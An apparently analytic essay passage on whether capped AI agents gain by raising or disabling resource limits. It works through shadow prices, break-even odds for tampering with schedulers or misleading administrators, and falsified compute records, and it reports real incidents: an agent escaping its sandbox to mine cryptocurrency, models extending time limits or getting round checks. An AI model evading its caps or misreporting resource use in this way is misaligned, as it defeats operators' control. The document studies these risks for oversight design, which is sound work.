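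Other inputs have no obvious unit. The operator can count the hours that colleagues spend helping the agent, but two minutes with the person who built the dataset may save more work than a day with someone who has never seen it. Earlier work is even harder to measure. Suppose the agent downloads and builds on a free model that another group spent 10,000 GPU-hours training. The operator could record 10,000 hours, one minute of downloading, or nothing. Recording 10,000 hours would rule out a normal and sensible way of working, and the other two options would let the agent use a hundred times its budget.

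A complete list of resources would also need the right rate for each. Suppose the operator learns about the neighbouring cluster and counts each hour there as a tenth of a GPU-hour. Using all 100 of the cluster's hours takes 10 hours from the agent's budget and leaves 90, so the agent reaches √950, or 30.8, compared with 31.6 when the cluster was not counted. The agent still behaves almost exactly as before. At a rate of one for one, it would gain nothing by using the cluster. If rates were too high, the agent would redo work that a colleague could have handed over in a minute.

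An incomplete ledger can still be good enough if the agent can reach few of the resources it leaves out. Each mathematics run in *R³-Bench* took place in a container with one processor, about two gigabytes of memory and a two-hour time limit, so a model could use at most two processor-hours per run, however many operations it packed into a command. If the research agent could find only two spare GPU-hours outside its budget, its best value would rise from 22.36 to 22.58, and the operator could leave them out of the ledger without much worry. Drexler's translation system, which takes in a text and returns another, has even fewer ways to reach uncounted resources, while an agent with a web browser, an email account and a payment card has more than anyone could list in advance.

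This defence works only if the operator is right about which channels are open. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an agent called ROME, describes how the agent acted outside its intended sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain it) during training and diverted GPU capacity from training to cryptocurrency mining, which no prompt had asked for. The ROME team learned of the problem from firewall alerts and at first treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or an outside attack. The incident is evidence that operators can misjudge their own containment. The mining, which Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) called a "side hustle", did nothing for the tasks ROME had been set, so this is not a case of a capped agent finding extra compute for its job.

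## What an agent gains by raising or disabling the cap

A maximizing research agent with a cap of 100 GPU-hours can look for resources the cap doesn't cover, but it can also try to raise or disable the cap. It could ask its operator for more hours, persuade an administrator to grant them, or interfere with the scheduler. Any of these, if it worked, would give the agent more plans to choose from.

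### More plans never make the best one worse

Suppose P₁ is the set of plans open to the agent under the present cap, and P₂ is a larger set that contains every plan in P₁. As Sienicki and Sienicki show in their failure-mode analysis, the best achievable value cannot fall when the set grows:

best U(p) over P₂ ≥ best U(p) over P₁

After raising or disabling its cap, an agent can still choose the plan it would have chosen before, so its best available plan is at least as good by its own objective. This requires that the objective, the history so far and the model of the environment be the same in both cases, and that the old plans keep their values and remain available without extra time or resources. Real attempts to raise a cap can break that last condition because they take time, and an operator who notices one may end the run, which removes the old plans too.

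The gain may also be zero. In the first example, the research agent's four plans need 20, 100, 100 and 200 GPU-hours. Raising the cap from 100 to 200 lets it run both methods and raises its expected accuracy from 77 to 80 per cent. Raising the cap from 200 to 300 makes no new plan available, so expected accuracy stays the same. Raising it from 20 to 99 also adds nothing, but raising it from 99 to 100 lets the agent run the new method and adds four points.

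It also doesn't follow that a trained system will pursue the extra plans, or use them well if it gets them. Sienicki and Sienicki are careful on this point and in discussing a related 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues. The theorem shows that, under certain symmetries in the environment, optimal policies tend to prefer actions that keep options open. Power here means achievable value averaged over many possible objectives, so more power does not necessarily help with any particular one. The theorem also describes optimal policies, and a trained system may be far from optimal.

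### The price of one more hour

With a cap of B hours, the most value the agent can get is √(5B). The slope of that curve, √5/(2√B), is the shadow price, or the value of one more hour. Quadrupling the cap therefore halves the shadow price.

A tighter cap increases the agent's gain from each extra hour, but not from every change to the cap. The table shows how many points the agent would gain from four changes. The last column assumes that the operator's cluster has 1,000 GPU-hours available, all of which an agent with no cap could use.

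| Present cap (hours) | One more hour | 100 more hours | Twice the cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.22 | 13.82 | 4.63 | 59.53 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 9.26 | 9.26 | 48.35 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 5.28 | 18.52 | 25.99 |

An agent with a 25-hour budget gains less from doubling it than an agent with 400 hours does, because doubling adds only 25 hours. But the 25-hour agent gains more than twice as much as the 400-hour agent from disabling the cap. An operator who tightens a cap to make an agent safer therefore also increases what the agent gains by disabling the cap.

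These figures depend on an objective whose value keeps rising with compute. If the objective depends only on whether the agent succeeds, the gain cannot exceed the agent's remaining chance of failure.

### When an attempt is worth the risk

A maximizer does not try to change its cap just because a higher one would help. It compares the gain with what it might lose. Write V for the value of carrying on under the present cap, W for the value if an attempt succeeds, F for the value if it fails, and p for the chance of success. The attempt pays when pW + (1 − p)F is greater than V. As long as W is the largest of the three values, that means:

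p > (V − F)/(W − F)

Doubling the 100-hour budget would raise the agent's best value from 22.36 to 31.62. If the operator discards the whole result after a failed attempt, F is zero and the attempt raises the agent's expected value only if its chance of success exceeds 71 per cent. If failure loses the agent nothing, F equals V and any chance of success is enough. Most attempts would fall between these extremes. For example, an attempt that uses five GPU-hours whether or not it works needs a chance of success above about 6 per cent.

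An agent loses almost nothing if the operator refuses its request for more time, so a maximizer would ask whenever there was some chance of a yes. That is harmless if the request is honest, and an operator may well want to know that 100 more hours would improve the model. But the agent also gains from wording the request in whatever way is most likely to succeed, and U contains no term for how accurately it describes its need for the hours.

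An attempt can also fail without anyone noticing. If the agent loses its result only when someone catches it, an attempt is worth making only if success is at least 2.4 times as likely as being caught, because the agent would lose 22.36 points if caught and gain 9.26 if it succeeded. Unnoticed failures let it try again. An agent that makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

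Tightening the cap can also lower the chance of success an agent needs to justify trying to raise it. If success brings 100 extra hours and failure forfeits everything, the agent needs an 89 per cent chance of success when its cap is 400 hours, 71 per cent at 100, 45 per cent at 25 and 30 per cent at 10. An agent with a smaller budget loses less if it fails and values the extra hours more. If success would instead double the cap, the threshold is 71 per cent at every budget, because the possible loss and gain shrink in proportion.

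The operator cannot raise these thresholds by threatening something worse than discarding the model, because a discarded model already scores zero and U never falls below zero in this example. If the objective itself deducted 50 points for a failed attempt, the threshold for doubling would rise from 71 to 89 per cent.

The p in these sums is the agent's own estimate. An agent that believes it has an 80 per cent chance will make the attempt even if its true chance is 50 per cent. It then averages 15.8 points, compared with the 22.4 it could have had by staying within the cap. More accurate estimates would make this agent more likely to stay within the cap, but would make an agent that underestimates its chances less likely to do so.

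### A causal test for the incentive

Whether an agent has any reason to influence its cap depends on how the cap is connected to its objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check this with a diagram. The diagram has one point for the agent's decision, one for its objective, and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one point to another means the first directly affects the second.

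The test is whether the agent could use its decision to affect its objective through some variable X. Everitt and colleagues imagine that X responds as if the agent had made a different decision, while everything else the decision affects stays as it was. If this changes the expected value of the objective under every optimal policy, the agent has what they call an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that this incentive is impossible unless a path of arrows in the diagram leads from the decision through X to the objective. If there is such a path, the incentive exists for some ways of filling in the diagram's numbers, though not necessarily for the actual ones.

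The main example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain from changing what people think. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer earns reward, provided the predictions are about the original user.

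"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" distinguishes an agent's incentive to control a variable from the value of control, which is what the agent would gain if it could set that variable, whether or not it can. In the paper's example of a system that recommends posts to get clicks, the opinions users held before seeing any posts have value of control because they affect clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because no recommendation can alter them.

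When the scheduler's limit binds, it affects how many hours the agent gets and therefore how accurate the model is. The agent has a control incentive if its decision can also affect the limit, for example through an administrator it can email. Enforcement removes this incentive if it closes every such route, which is difficult in practice. The value of control remains because the agent would still do better with a higher limit, so the incentive returns if a route opens later.

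When the limit is stated in the prompt, an agent that obeys it has more incentive to get it raised than one that ignores it. An agent that ranks plans by accuracy alone gains nothing from changing the stated limit, because it will ignore the limit anyway. An agent that accepts only plans within the operator's current limit does have a reason to influence that limit, since permission to use 200 hours would let it run both methods. The operator could remove this incentive by telling the agent to respect the figure given on Monday, whatever anyone says later, but the agent would then ignore an operator who wanted to reduce the budget on Wednesday.

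Under a compute penalty, an agent may gain by falsifying the record of its compute use. At 0.04 accuracy points per GPU-hour, the agent's best plan was the new method, which scored 73. If the penalty depends on recorded hours and the agent can make the record show zero, running both methods scores 80. A false record gains the agent nothing if the penalty depends on the hours it actually used.

The same question applies to a ceiling on the objective. An agent that needs a model with 75 per cent accuracy has no reason to raise that ceiling, because a better model is worth no more to it. But if its objective is to get a pass from a scoring program, it may gain by lowering the pass mark. Even with the ceiling in place, extra hours can still improve the agent's chance of success.

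An operator could apply the idea behind the recommender's redesign by running the agent's training recipe afresh for exactly 100 GPU-hours and scoring the result instead of the agent's finished model. The agent would then gain nothing from a longer final run, but it would still gain from raising the cap because it could spend the extra hours comparing recipes.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot compare the strength of incentives. It would treat a cap with a shadow price of 0.001 the same as one with a shadow price of 10. Users also have to know which arrows belong in the causal diagrams, and the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. Side effects are a separate matter, since an agent can accidentally crash a scheduler it had no incentive to control.

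### Arms races and restraint

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable agents would work hard to get past restrictions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described tendencies he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot would seek resources because they would help it play chess, and it would resist shutdown because being switched off would mean no more games. It would do this without valuing resources or staying on for their own sake.

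The part of the argument closest to caps is about barriers that stop a system from improving its own code. In the following year's version of the paper, Omohundro (2008) argues that an intelligent system would treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, and might try to convince a human to make the change for it. Outside constraints on self-improvement would therefore lead to "an arms race of measures and countermeasures". In the talk, he said that making the system averse to changing itself would not be enough, because it might build other agents to do the work it could not.

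The argument applies less directly to a budget for a single job. Omohundro thought self-improvement especially valuable because a better algorithm helps a system forever, whereas the research agent's extra hours help only until Friday. He also thought a system would go to great lengths only if the payoff was great enough. For an agent that has 400 hours and would lose everything if it failed, trying to get 100 more is not worthwhile unless the chance of success is at least 89 per cent. An operator can stop the race at that point by keeping the agent's chances below the threshold. But a more capable agent may have better chances against the same barrier, so a countermeasure that was good enough for one model may fail with its successor.

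In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gives a reason why an AI might hold back. He imagines a world in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength. If it could build up strength by itself, it would do so for as long as the resources it could seize were worth more than what it gave up to get stronger. Under some conditions, it would end up with everything.

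Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals. To gain power, the paperclip maker must switch on an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. That AI would be stronger than the paperclip maker, have different goals, and want the paperclip maker's resources. In the model, humans lose control of an AI under these same conditions. The paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI. It does switch on research AIs, because they have no power to take anything and it can withhold resources from them.

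Suppose the research agent could start a helper whose job is to obtain more compute. If the helper is certain to keep everything, starting it would take the agent from 22.4 points to zero. If the helper hands over 100 extra hours with probability p and otherwise takes everything, the agent again breaks even when p is 71 per cent. Gans's result is the case where p is zero. An agent that was good at controlling its helpers would show much less restraint.

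Gans considers whether the maker could solve the problem by giving the new AI the goal of handing resources over. He doubts it, because the new AI could never be sure it had enough power to do its job, and so might keep accumulating more. He also concedes that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, and leaves open whether one can. His reasoning doesn't cover an agent that simply emails an administrator to ask that its resource cap be raised by 100 hours. That agent has not built anything that could turn against it, so it doesn't have that reason to hold back.

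### What agents have done about their limits

The company Sakana AI led the development of a system that uses language models to think of research ideas, run experiments and write up the results. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), when its experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Extra time may well have been useful to the earlier system. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute per paper went with better papers, as judged by an automated reviewer. If the same was true of the earlier system, its time limit had a positive shadow price, meaning that more time would have improved its results, and a maximizer could have had a reason to extend the limit.

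But the system was a weak planner. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent assessment, found that coding errors stopped it from carrying out five of twelve ideas, and that it often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. Its coding assistant could revise an experiment up to five times, and may have handled a timeout as another error to fix, which a longer limit would do. This seems at least as likely as the system having worked out the value of more time.

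The more recent case involves a much more capable model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model trained for very long tasks sometimes acted outside its permitted limits or against instructions while pursuing a user's goal, and that OpenAI paused access until it had improved the model and its safeguards. These limits governed what the model could reach and do, so the case is only indirect evidence about resource caps. Earlier models had usually stopped at such limits and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, as a maximizer would if it lost little by failing.

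OpenAI's account also suggests other explanations. In one incident, the model had received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong ones. OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training to correct this produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. A model that has forgotten a limit is not trying to defeat it. But forgetting cannot explain every incident, because in another the model said in its reasoning that it was acting to get around a check. This is evidence that the model intended to get around one check for one task, but it does not show whether the model values freedom from limits more generally.

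An optimizer can get around a limit without intending to. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2002 experiment in which two researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. They had removed the capacitors, which such a circuit would normally need. The algorithm only varied circuits and kept the ones that scored well, but it produced a circuit that made up for the missing parts by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and amplifying them. From this anecdote and five others, Dharna and colleagues conclude that optimizers treat guardrails as part of the environment to be mastered. They chose all 26 anecdotes in their collection because they were surprising, so the anecdotes cannot show how often this happens.

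Researchers who study shutdown have to be similarly careful about motive. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small language model chooses between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios. The study counts a choice to continue as shutdown avoidance, but includes the caveat that this "does not demonstrate" a self-preservation objective, motive or intention. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a paper on measuring agents' propensity for instrumental behaviour, cites a 2025 post in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ask whether ambiguous instructions could explain apparent resistance to shutdown.

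The break-even calculation could help distinguish some of these explanations. A maximizer should leave its limit alone when more time would not help, or when it would lose too much if the attempt failed. It should be more willing to risk trying for the same number of extra hours when its cap is tight. A system that treats every timeout as an error to clear would extend the limit in all these cases, and one that had misunderstood its instructions should stop once they were clear. The incidents at Sakana and OpenAI arose in ordinary use and testing, which did not systematically vary the value of extra time or the consequences of failure, so they do not show which explanation is right.

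## Why a goal that can be finished still rewards chasing certainty

The research agent had so much to gain from lifting its resource cap partly because its score could always go higher. The operator could change that by capping the objective, so that all that counts is whether the model reaches 75 per cent accuracy. But even after producing such a model, a maximizer will keep working as long as anything it could do would make success more likely.

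### A million paperclips and one cauldron

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. A machine told to make as many paperclips as possible has a use for every resource it can reach. Bostrom argued that asking for exactly one million might not solve this, because the machine could never quite rule out a miscount or a false memory of having made them. It might therefore always expect slightly more value from continuing than from stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives the same example with ten paperclips and classifies it as "infrastructure profusion", where an AI puts most resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

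In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In Arbital's version, the broomstick maximizes an objective worth 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1pm, and 0 otherwise. A few buckets should be enough, but the broomstick is never completely sure that the cauldron is full enough, because its cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted. Each extra bucket makes it slightly more likely that the cauldron is full enough, so the broomstick keeps pouring.

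Both examples depend on the same step. The ceiling applies to outcomes. A plan is worth its probability of success, so it reaches the ceiling only if success is certain. Arbital appeals to Cromwell's Rule, the principle that we should not give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic alone does not settle. There can then be an endless series of plans, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each taking more effort than the last and each ranking higher:

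E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

Cromwell's Rule keeps the probability that the goal has been met below 1, but it does not guarantee that some further action can always raise that probability. If the broomstick's only remaining doubt is whether its whole world is an illusion, another bucket may not reduce that doubt, in which case pouring is no better than stopping.

Checking also helps only if the agent can act on what it finds. The objective depends on how many paperclips there are, so knowing that there are a million does not in itself advance it. A recount raises the chance of success because the machine would correct any error it found. The wording of the goal affects which kind of extra effort is useful. The broomstick needs the cauldron to be at least 90 per cent full, so it can raise its chance of success by pouring in more water. A machine that needs exactly a million paperclips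 would miss its target by making spares, so it recounts instead.

### Ten hours of checking

Suppose the research agent has used 90 of its 100 GPU-hours and has a model that seems to reach 75 per cent. It puts its residual doubt at 1 per cent, because there may be a fault it has missed. Each check takes one GPU-hour and, if there is a fault, has an even chance of finding and repairing it. Each check therefore halves the doubt, and after n checks:

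residual doubt = 0.01 × (1/2)ⁿ

| Hours of checking | Residual doubt | About one in | Gain from one more hour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 800 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 6,400 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.0005 |

The agent spends all ten hours on checking because every check raises its chance of success and unspent hours are worth nothing to it. An engineer would probably stop after one or two checks. The tenth check adds about one in 100,000 to the chance of success, and an eleventh hour would add about half that.

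This assumes that checking is harmless. If each check also had a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the model beyond repair, the sixth would still be worth running but the seventh would not, and the agent would leave four hours unused. It also assumes that every check is as good as the last, but an agent that had misread the target could run the same wrong test ten times and learn nothing.

### How much breaking the cap can gain

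Retellings of the paperclip example often leave out how little the agent can gain by breaking its cap. If its residual doubt under the cap is d, its chance of success is already 1 − d. Nothing can raise that above 1, so the gain is at most d. Now suppose that an attempt to break the cap has a probability r of ruining the task. Even if the attempt otherwise makes success certain, it is worth only 1 − r. It therefore pays only if:

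1 − r > 1 − d, which means r < d

With ten hours left for checking, the agent can reduce its doubt to about one in 100,000 without touching the cap. It will then leave the scheduler alone if there is even a two in 100,000 chance that the operator would discard its model. With the open-ended objective, it would have accepted up to a 29 per cent chance of losing everything to double its budget.

Under Cromwell's Rule, an agent that cannot be certain of its finished model cannot be certain that tampering is safe either. Whether Bostrom's machine keeps seizing resources therefore depends on whether the tiny probability that the model is flawed is larger than the tiny probability that tampering is unsafe, and the rule does not determine which is larger.

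In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns that saying an AI "will be incentivised" to get something may mean only that the thing would be useful to it, which does not show that the AI will pursue it. Gallow also considers what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random, and finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which fits the agent's ten hours of checking, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

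The agent has much more to gain from breaking the cap when the task is hard. If its chance of success under the cap is only 30 per cent, breaking the cap could raise that chance by up to 70 percentage points. If the attempt would guarantee success unless it ended in ruin, the agent gains from trying whenever the risk of ruin is below 70 per cent. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI turns the whole Earth into computing resources to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. One proof would complete the task, but until the AI has it, its chance of finding one may be low, so the ceiling on its objective does little to limit what it gains from more computing power.

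Before it starts work, the research agent is in between. Thorough tuning has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 75 per cent accuracy within the 100-hour cap, and running both methods for 200 hours has a 90 per cent chance, so the agent would accept up to an 11 per cent risk of ruin to get the extra 100 hours.

A tight cap can also make an easy task harder by leaving no time to check the work. If the operator had allowed the agent only 90 hours, it would have finished with its doubt still at 1 per cent. It could then have gained about a thousand times as much from breaking the cap as it could after ten checks. For a goal of this kind, a slightly generous cap gives the agent less reason to break it than a tight one.

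The deterrent disappears if an attempt is safe. Suppose the agent can copy its model to a neighbouring department's cluster and run more tests there, with no risk to the original. Even a gain of one in 100,000 is then worth having. The operator can also remove the deterrent by protecting finished work from loss. Suppose the agent has stored the model in an archive from which nobody can delete anything, and the operator will accept a corrected version at any time before Friday. Nothing the agent does can then undo its success if the stored model is good, and more compute may help it replace the model if it is faulty.

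Capping the agent's gain does not limit the harm it may do to others. Flooding the workshop does not endanger the water in the cauldron, so the broomstick would flood it to raise the probability of a full cauldron by 0.00001 as readily as by 0.7.

### Goals with a date

Adding a time limit to a goal already limited in size removes the incentive to keep chasing certainty after the deadline, provided the objective depends on what happened and not on a record the agent could still alter. If the goal is to get milk within ten minutes, then after ten minutes the milk has either arrived or not, and further checking changes nothing.

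Setting a deadline does not restrain an agent before that time. The broomstick already has a deadline of 1pm, and it floods the workshop before then. A deadline also does not make an agent careful afterwards. Arbital notes that a milder version of the broomstick could destroy the world after 1pm, because nothing in its goal rules that out.

How much an agent does before a deadline depends on whether it has time to prepare. Suppose the Friday deadline is the research agent's only cap, so nobody counts its GPU-hours. It starts with one program that can run one check per hour, and it can instead spend an hour doubling the number of such programs. This is what it can do in its last ten hours:

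| Hours spent doubling | Hours spent checking | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 96 |
| 8 | 2 | 512 |
| 9 | 1 | 512 |

The agent's best plan is to spend eight or nine of the ten hours multiplying its checkers. This adds less than one in 100,000 to its chance of success, compared with running ten ordinary checks. With one hour left, it would just run a check, and with two, it would gain nothing by doubling its checkers first. *Superintelligence 12* notes more generally that long-term investment is less valuable relative to direct work when time horizons are short and goals take few resources to fulfil. The deadline in an order for a million paperclips by 2040 is too distant to count as a short horizon.

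"Within ten minutes" leaves little time to prepare only if the ten minutes start when the order is placed. If someone orders milk on Monday for delivery between 9:00 and 9:10 on Friday, the agent has four days to line up spare drivers and spare milk. A fast agent could also do more in ten minutes than a person. Turner mentions reasoning at up to a million times the speed of the human brain, which would fit about 19 years of thought into ten minutes, though it wouldn't shorten the distance to the shop.

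A goal to do something "as soon as possible" works differently. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for the agent to develop technology or hoard resources first, because that would only delay the milk. The example shows, as Gallow intends, that some goals give an agent no reason to gather resources, but it depends on the errand being short. An agent asked to develop a vaccine as soon as possible might well finish sooner by building a laboratory first.

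The milk example also stops at the delivery, but the agent might later doubt whether it went to the right house, and late milk is better than none. Suppose the milk is worth 1 if it arrives at once and loses half its value every ten minutes. The agent delivers it after ten minutes and is 99 per cent sure that it went to the right house. A second delivery ten minutes later would be worth 0.25 if the first had failed, so it adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the expected value. This gain shrinks as time passes but never reaches zero, whereas with a ten-minute limit there would be no gain once the time ran out.

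An agent with a yearly quota, such as 10 million paperclips every year, would put future quotas at risk if it seized resources to recount this year's paperclips, because people might resist and stop all later production. Suppose the agent has a 99 per cent chance of meeting its quota in each of 20 years, and each success is worth 1, for an expected total of 19.8. Making this year's success certain would add only 0.01, so a risk of about one in 2,000 of losing all 20 years would be enough to deter it.

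But better counting equipment usually lasts more than a year. If the same seizure removed the doubt from all 20 years, it would add 0.2, and the agent would accept a risk of up to 1 per cent, the same limit as for a single order with a 1 per cent doubt. Unlike an agent with one order due today, an agent with a quota also has reasons to secure its supplies and prevent anyone from closing the factory next year.

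### Coding agents that keep going

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measures how long real agents continue after they have solved a task. It uses SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which an agent gets a description of a software problem and has to fix the code. The researchers saved the agent's changes after every step and later ran each distinct version through the benchmark's official tests, which the agent never saw. This showed when the first correct fix appeared and how long the agent continued afterwards. The main results cover two models on a set of Python tasks (Verified) and a set in nine programming languages (Multilingual). All figures except the limits are medians over solved runs.

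| Model and task set | First correct fix (step) | Agent stops (step) | Share of steps after the fix | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 48 | 35% | 100 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 37% | 100 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 95 | 60% | 250 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 54% | 250 |

Two commercial models behaved similarly on the Python tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 took 54 per cent of its steps after the fix, and GPT-6 Luna took 36 per cent. In the settings that Cim and colleagues broke down by activity, 48 to 63 per cent of the steps after the fix were spent running tests or doing other verification.

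These agents typically stopped with about half their steps or more unused, unlike the research agent in its last ten hours, which they resemble at first sight. Only 1 to 4 per cent of solved runs reached a limit on steps or on the amount of text the model could handle. A maximizer with a capped objective would have continued to the limit if its checks were harmless. But checks were sometimes followed by harmful changes. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that found a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. A maximizer that knew this might also stop early, so the unused steps do not settle the question either.

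The amount of checking also depends on the instructions. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), a study from the company PointFive, varied the wording of 24 coding tasks while keeping the tasks the same. Asking for unusually strong certainty made all six open-weight models screened re-verify things they had already settled. It added a median of 1.75 tool calls after the task was solved, without making success more likely. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a set of tests six times after it had passed. Runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none, though that comparison covers all the wordings and does not isolate the effect of asking for certainty. A model that checks more when asked to be certain may just be following instructions.

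### Checks that miss the fault

Much of this checking is reasonable, because an agent with one apparently complete solution should often put the chance that it is wrong far above 1 per cent. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. They used language models to find the point where each agent first had a complete solution, recreated the agent's work up to that point, and ran the official test on it. The agents went on to check their solutions in 99.53 per cent of cases, but caught only 61.43 per cent of the wrong ones. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52 per cent of the time.

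An agent that knew these figures would estimate about a 48 per cent chance that its solution was still wrong after passing a check, so it would have good reason to continue. Work done after the first complete solution did raise accuracy, by 25.4 percentage points on average. *Termination Lag* uses hindsight to start counting once the fix is already correct, so later work can only look wasteful or harmful. Luo and colleagues started counting at the first complete solution, right or wrong, and so included the errors that later work repaired.

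Real checks were also weaker than the invented checks that repaired half of all faults. The agents repaired 49.36 per cent of the errors they detected. Multiplying the average detection and repair rates suggests that they fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions over all their work after the first complete solution, rather than in each hour of checking.

An agent can check its work repeatedly and still miss some faults. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined all 45 tasks that one agent, openJiuwen running the model Kimi K3, failed on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4. Usually the problem came at the end of the run, when the agent had no reliable way to tell whether it had finished. In 35 cases it certified its own work. In one task the agent had to devise its own test of whether its model of a console matched the hardware's output. Real repairs cut the mismatch by more than 99%. The agent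 then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the hardware's output, got a mismatch of zero, and took this as proof of an exact match. Repeating that comparison would have made the agent more confident without improving the work.

Agents can also keep searching after judging the results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents had eight actions per question. When every search failed, they judged 97 to 100 per cent of the results useless, but most kept searching. Even after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions.

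When Zhang and colleagues told the smaller models about the action limit, the models tended to answer on their last permitted action. Doubling the limit to 16 moved their answers to the sixteenth action and roughly doubled their use of the failing tool, but they answered no more questions correctly. Using the whole budget is consistent with maximizing, but also with a rule of answering just before the limit. One of the smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering at once. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not been told about the limit, reached five useless results in a row on 284 questions. It answered only one of these on its own, but got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

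## How far enforcement answers the objection

An operator may not mind that an agent would gain from more resources, as long as the agent can't get them. Someone with a $50 prepaid card might like to spend $500, but the shop will decline the payment. Likewise, a maximizer would value one more GPU-hour at 0.11 points, but that makes little practical difference if the scheduler refuses every job after the hundredth hour and the research agent has no other way to compute.

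Enforcement works even if the operator does not know what the agent wants, which is hard to find out. The same limit stops an agent that schemes, one that has misread its instructions and one that is stuck in a loop. But enforcement answers only part of the objection, because it does not change what the agent does with the resources it is allowed. Even with a perfect scheduler, a maximizer would still overload the shared file server and spend its last ten hours on checks.

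The reply also depends on how the operator enforces the cap. An operator can rely on the agent's behavior, by stating the limit in the prompt or training the agent to keep to it. The operator can also rely on the agent's surroundings, by adding up its use afterwards, checking each action before it happens, or putting everything beyond the limit physically out of reach.

### A budget in the prompt

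*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overspend a budget they know about. The tests used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which a model answers requests by calling online services. Each task offered 20 services at invented prices of 5 to 50 per call, and the budget was always 50. In one setup the model had no cost information, and in another it knew the prices and saw its running total. The researchers also tried five methods that block spending beyond the budget.

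| Model and arrangement | Tasks over budget | Average spending | Tasks solved under the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no cost information | 65.5% | 102.1 | 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told the costs | 32.8% | 43.4 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, overspending blocked | 0% | 24.9 to 35.6 | 44.9% to 63.8% |
| GPT-5 nano, no cost information | 75.3% | 145.8 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5 nano, told the costs | 12.4% | 38.1 | 48.5% |
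| GPT-5 nano, overspending blocked | 0% | 29.2 to 36.2 | 52.8% to 76.0% |

Telling the models about costs helped a great deal, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on about a third of the tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the overspending to repeated retries and unproductive exploration. That looks more like a failure to stop than a deliberate attempt to get more resources, and the agents were not penalized for it.

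With overspending blocked, the agents also solved more tasks. Blocking alone does not explain this, because the methods also help the agent plan. The most successful, INTENT, uses a trained model to forecast the rest of the agent's plan before each call. It divides the price of each planned call by the estimated chance that the call will give the agent what it wants, assuming the agent will retry until it does. A call that costs 20 and has an even chance of working therefore counts as 40. If the forecast plan is too expensive, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent why, so that it can plan again. The guarantee against overspending comes from a simpler rule that blocks any call whose price exceeds the remaining budget.

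### Training an agent to keep to its budget

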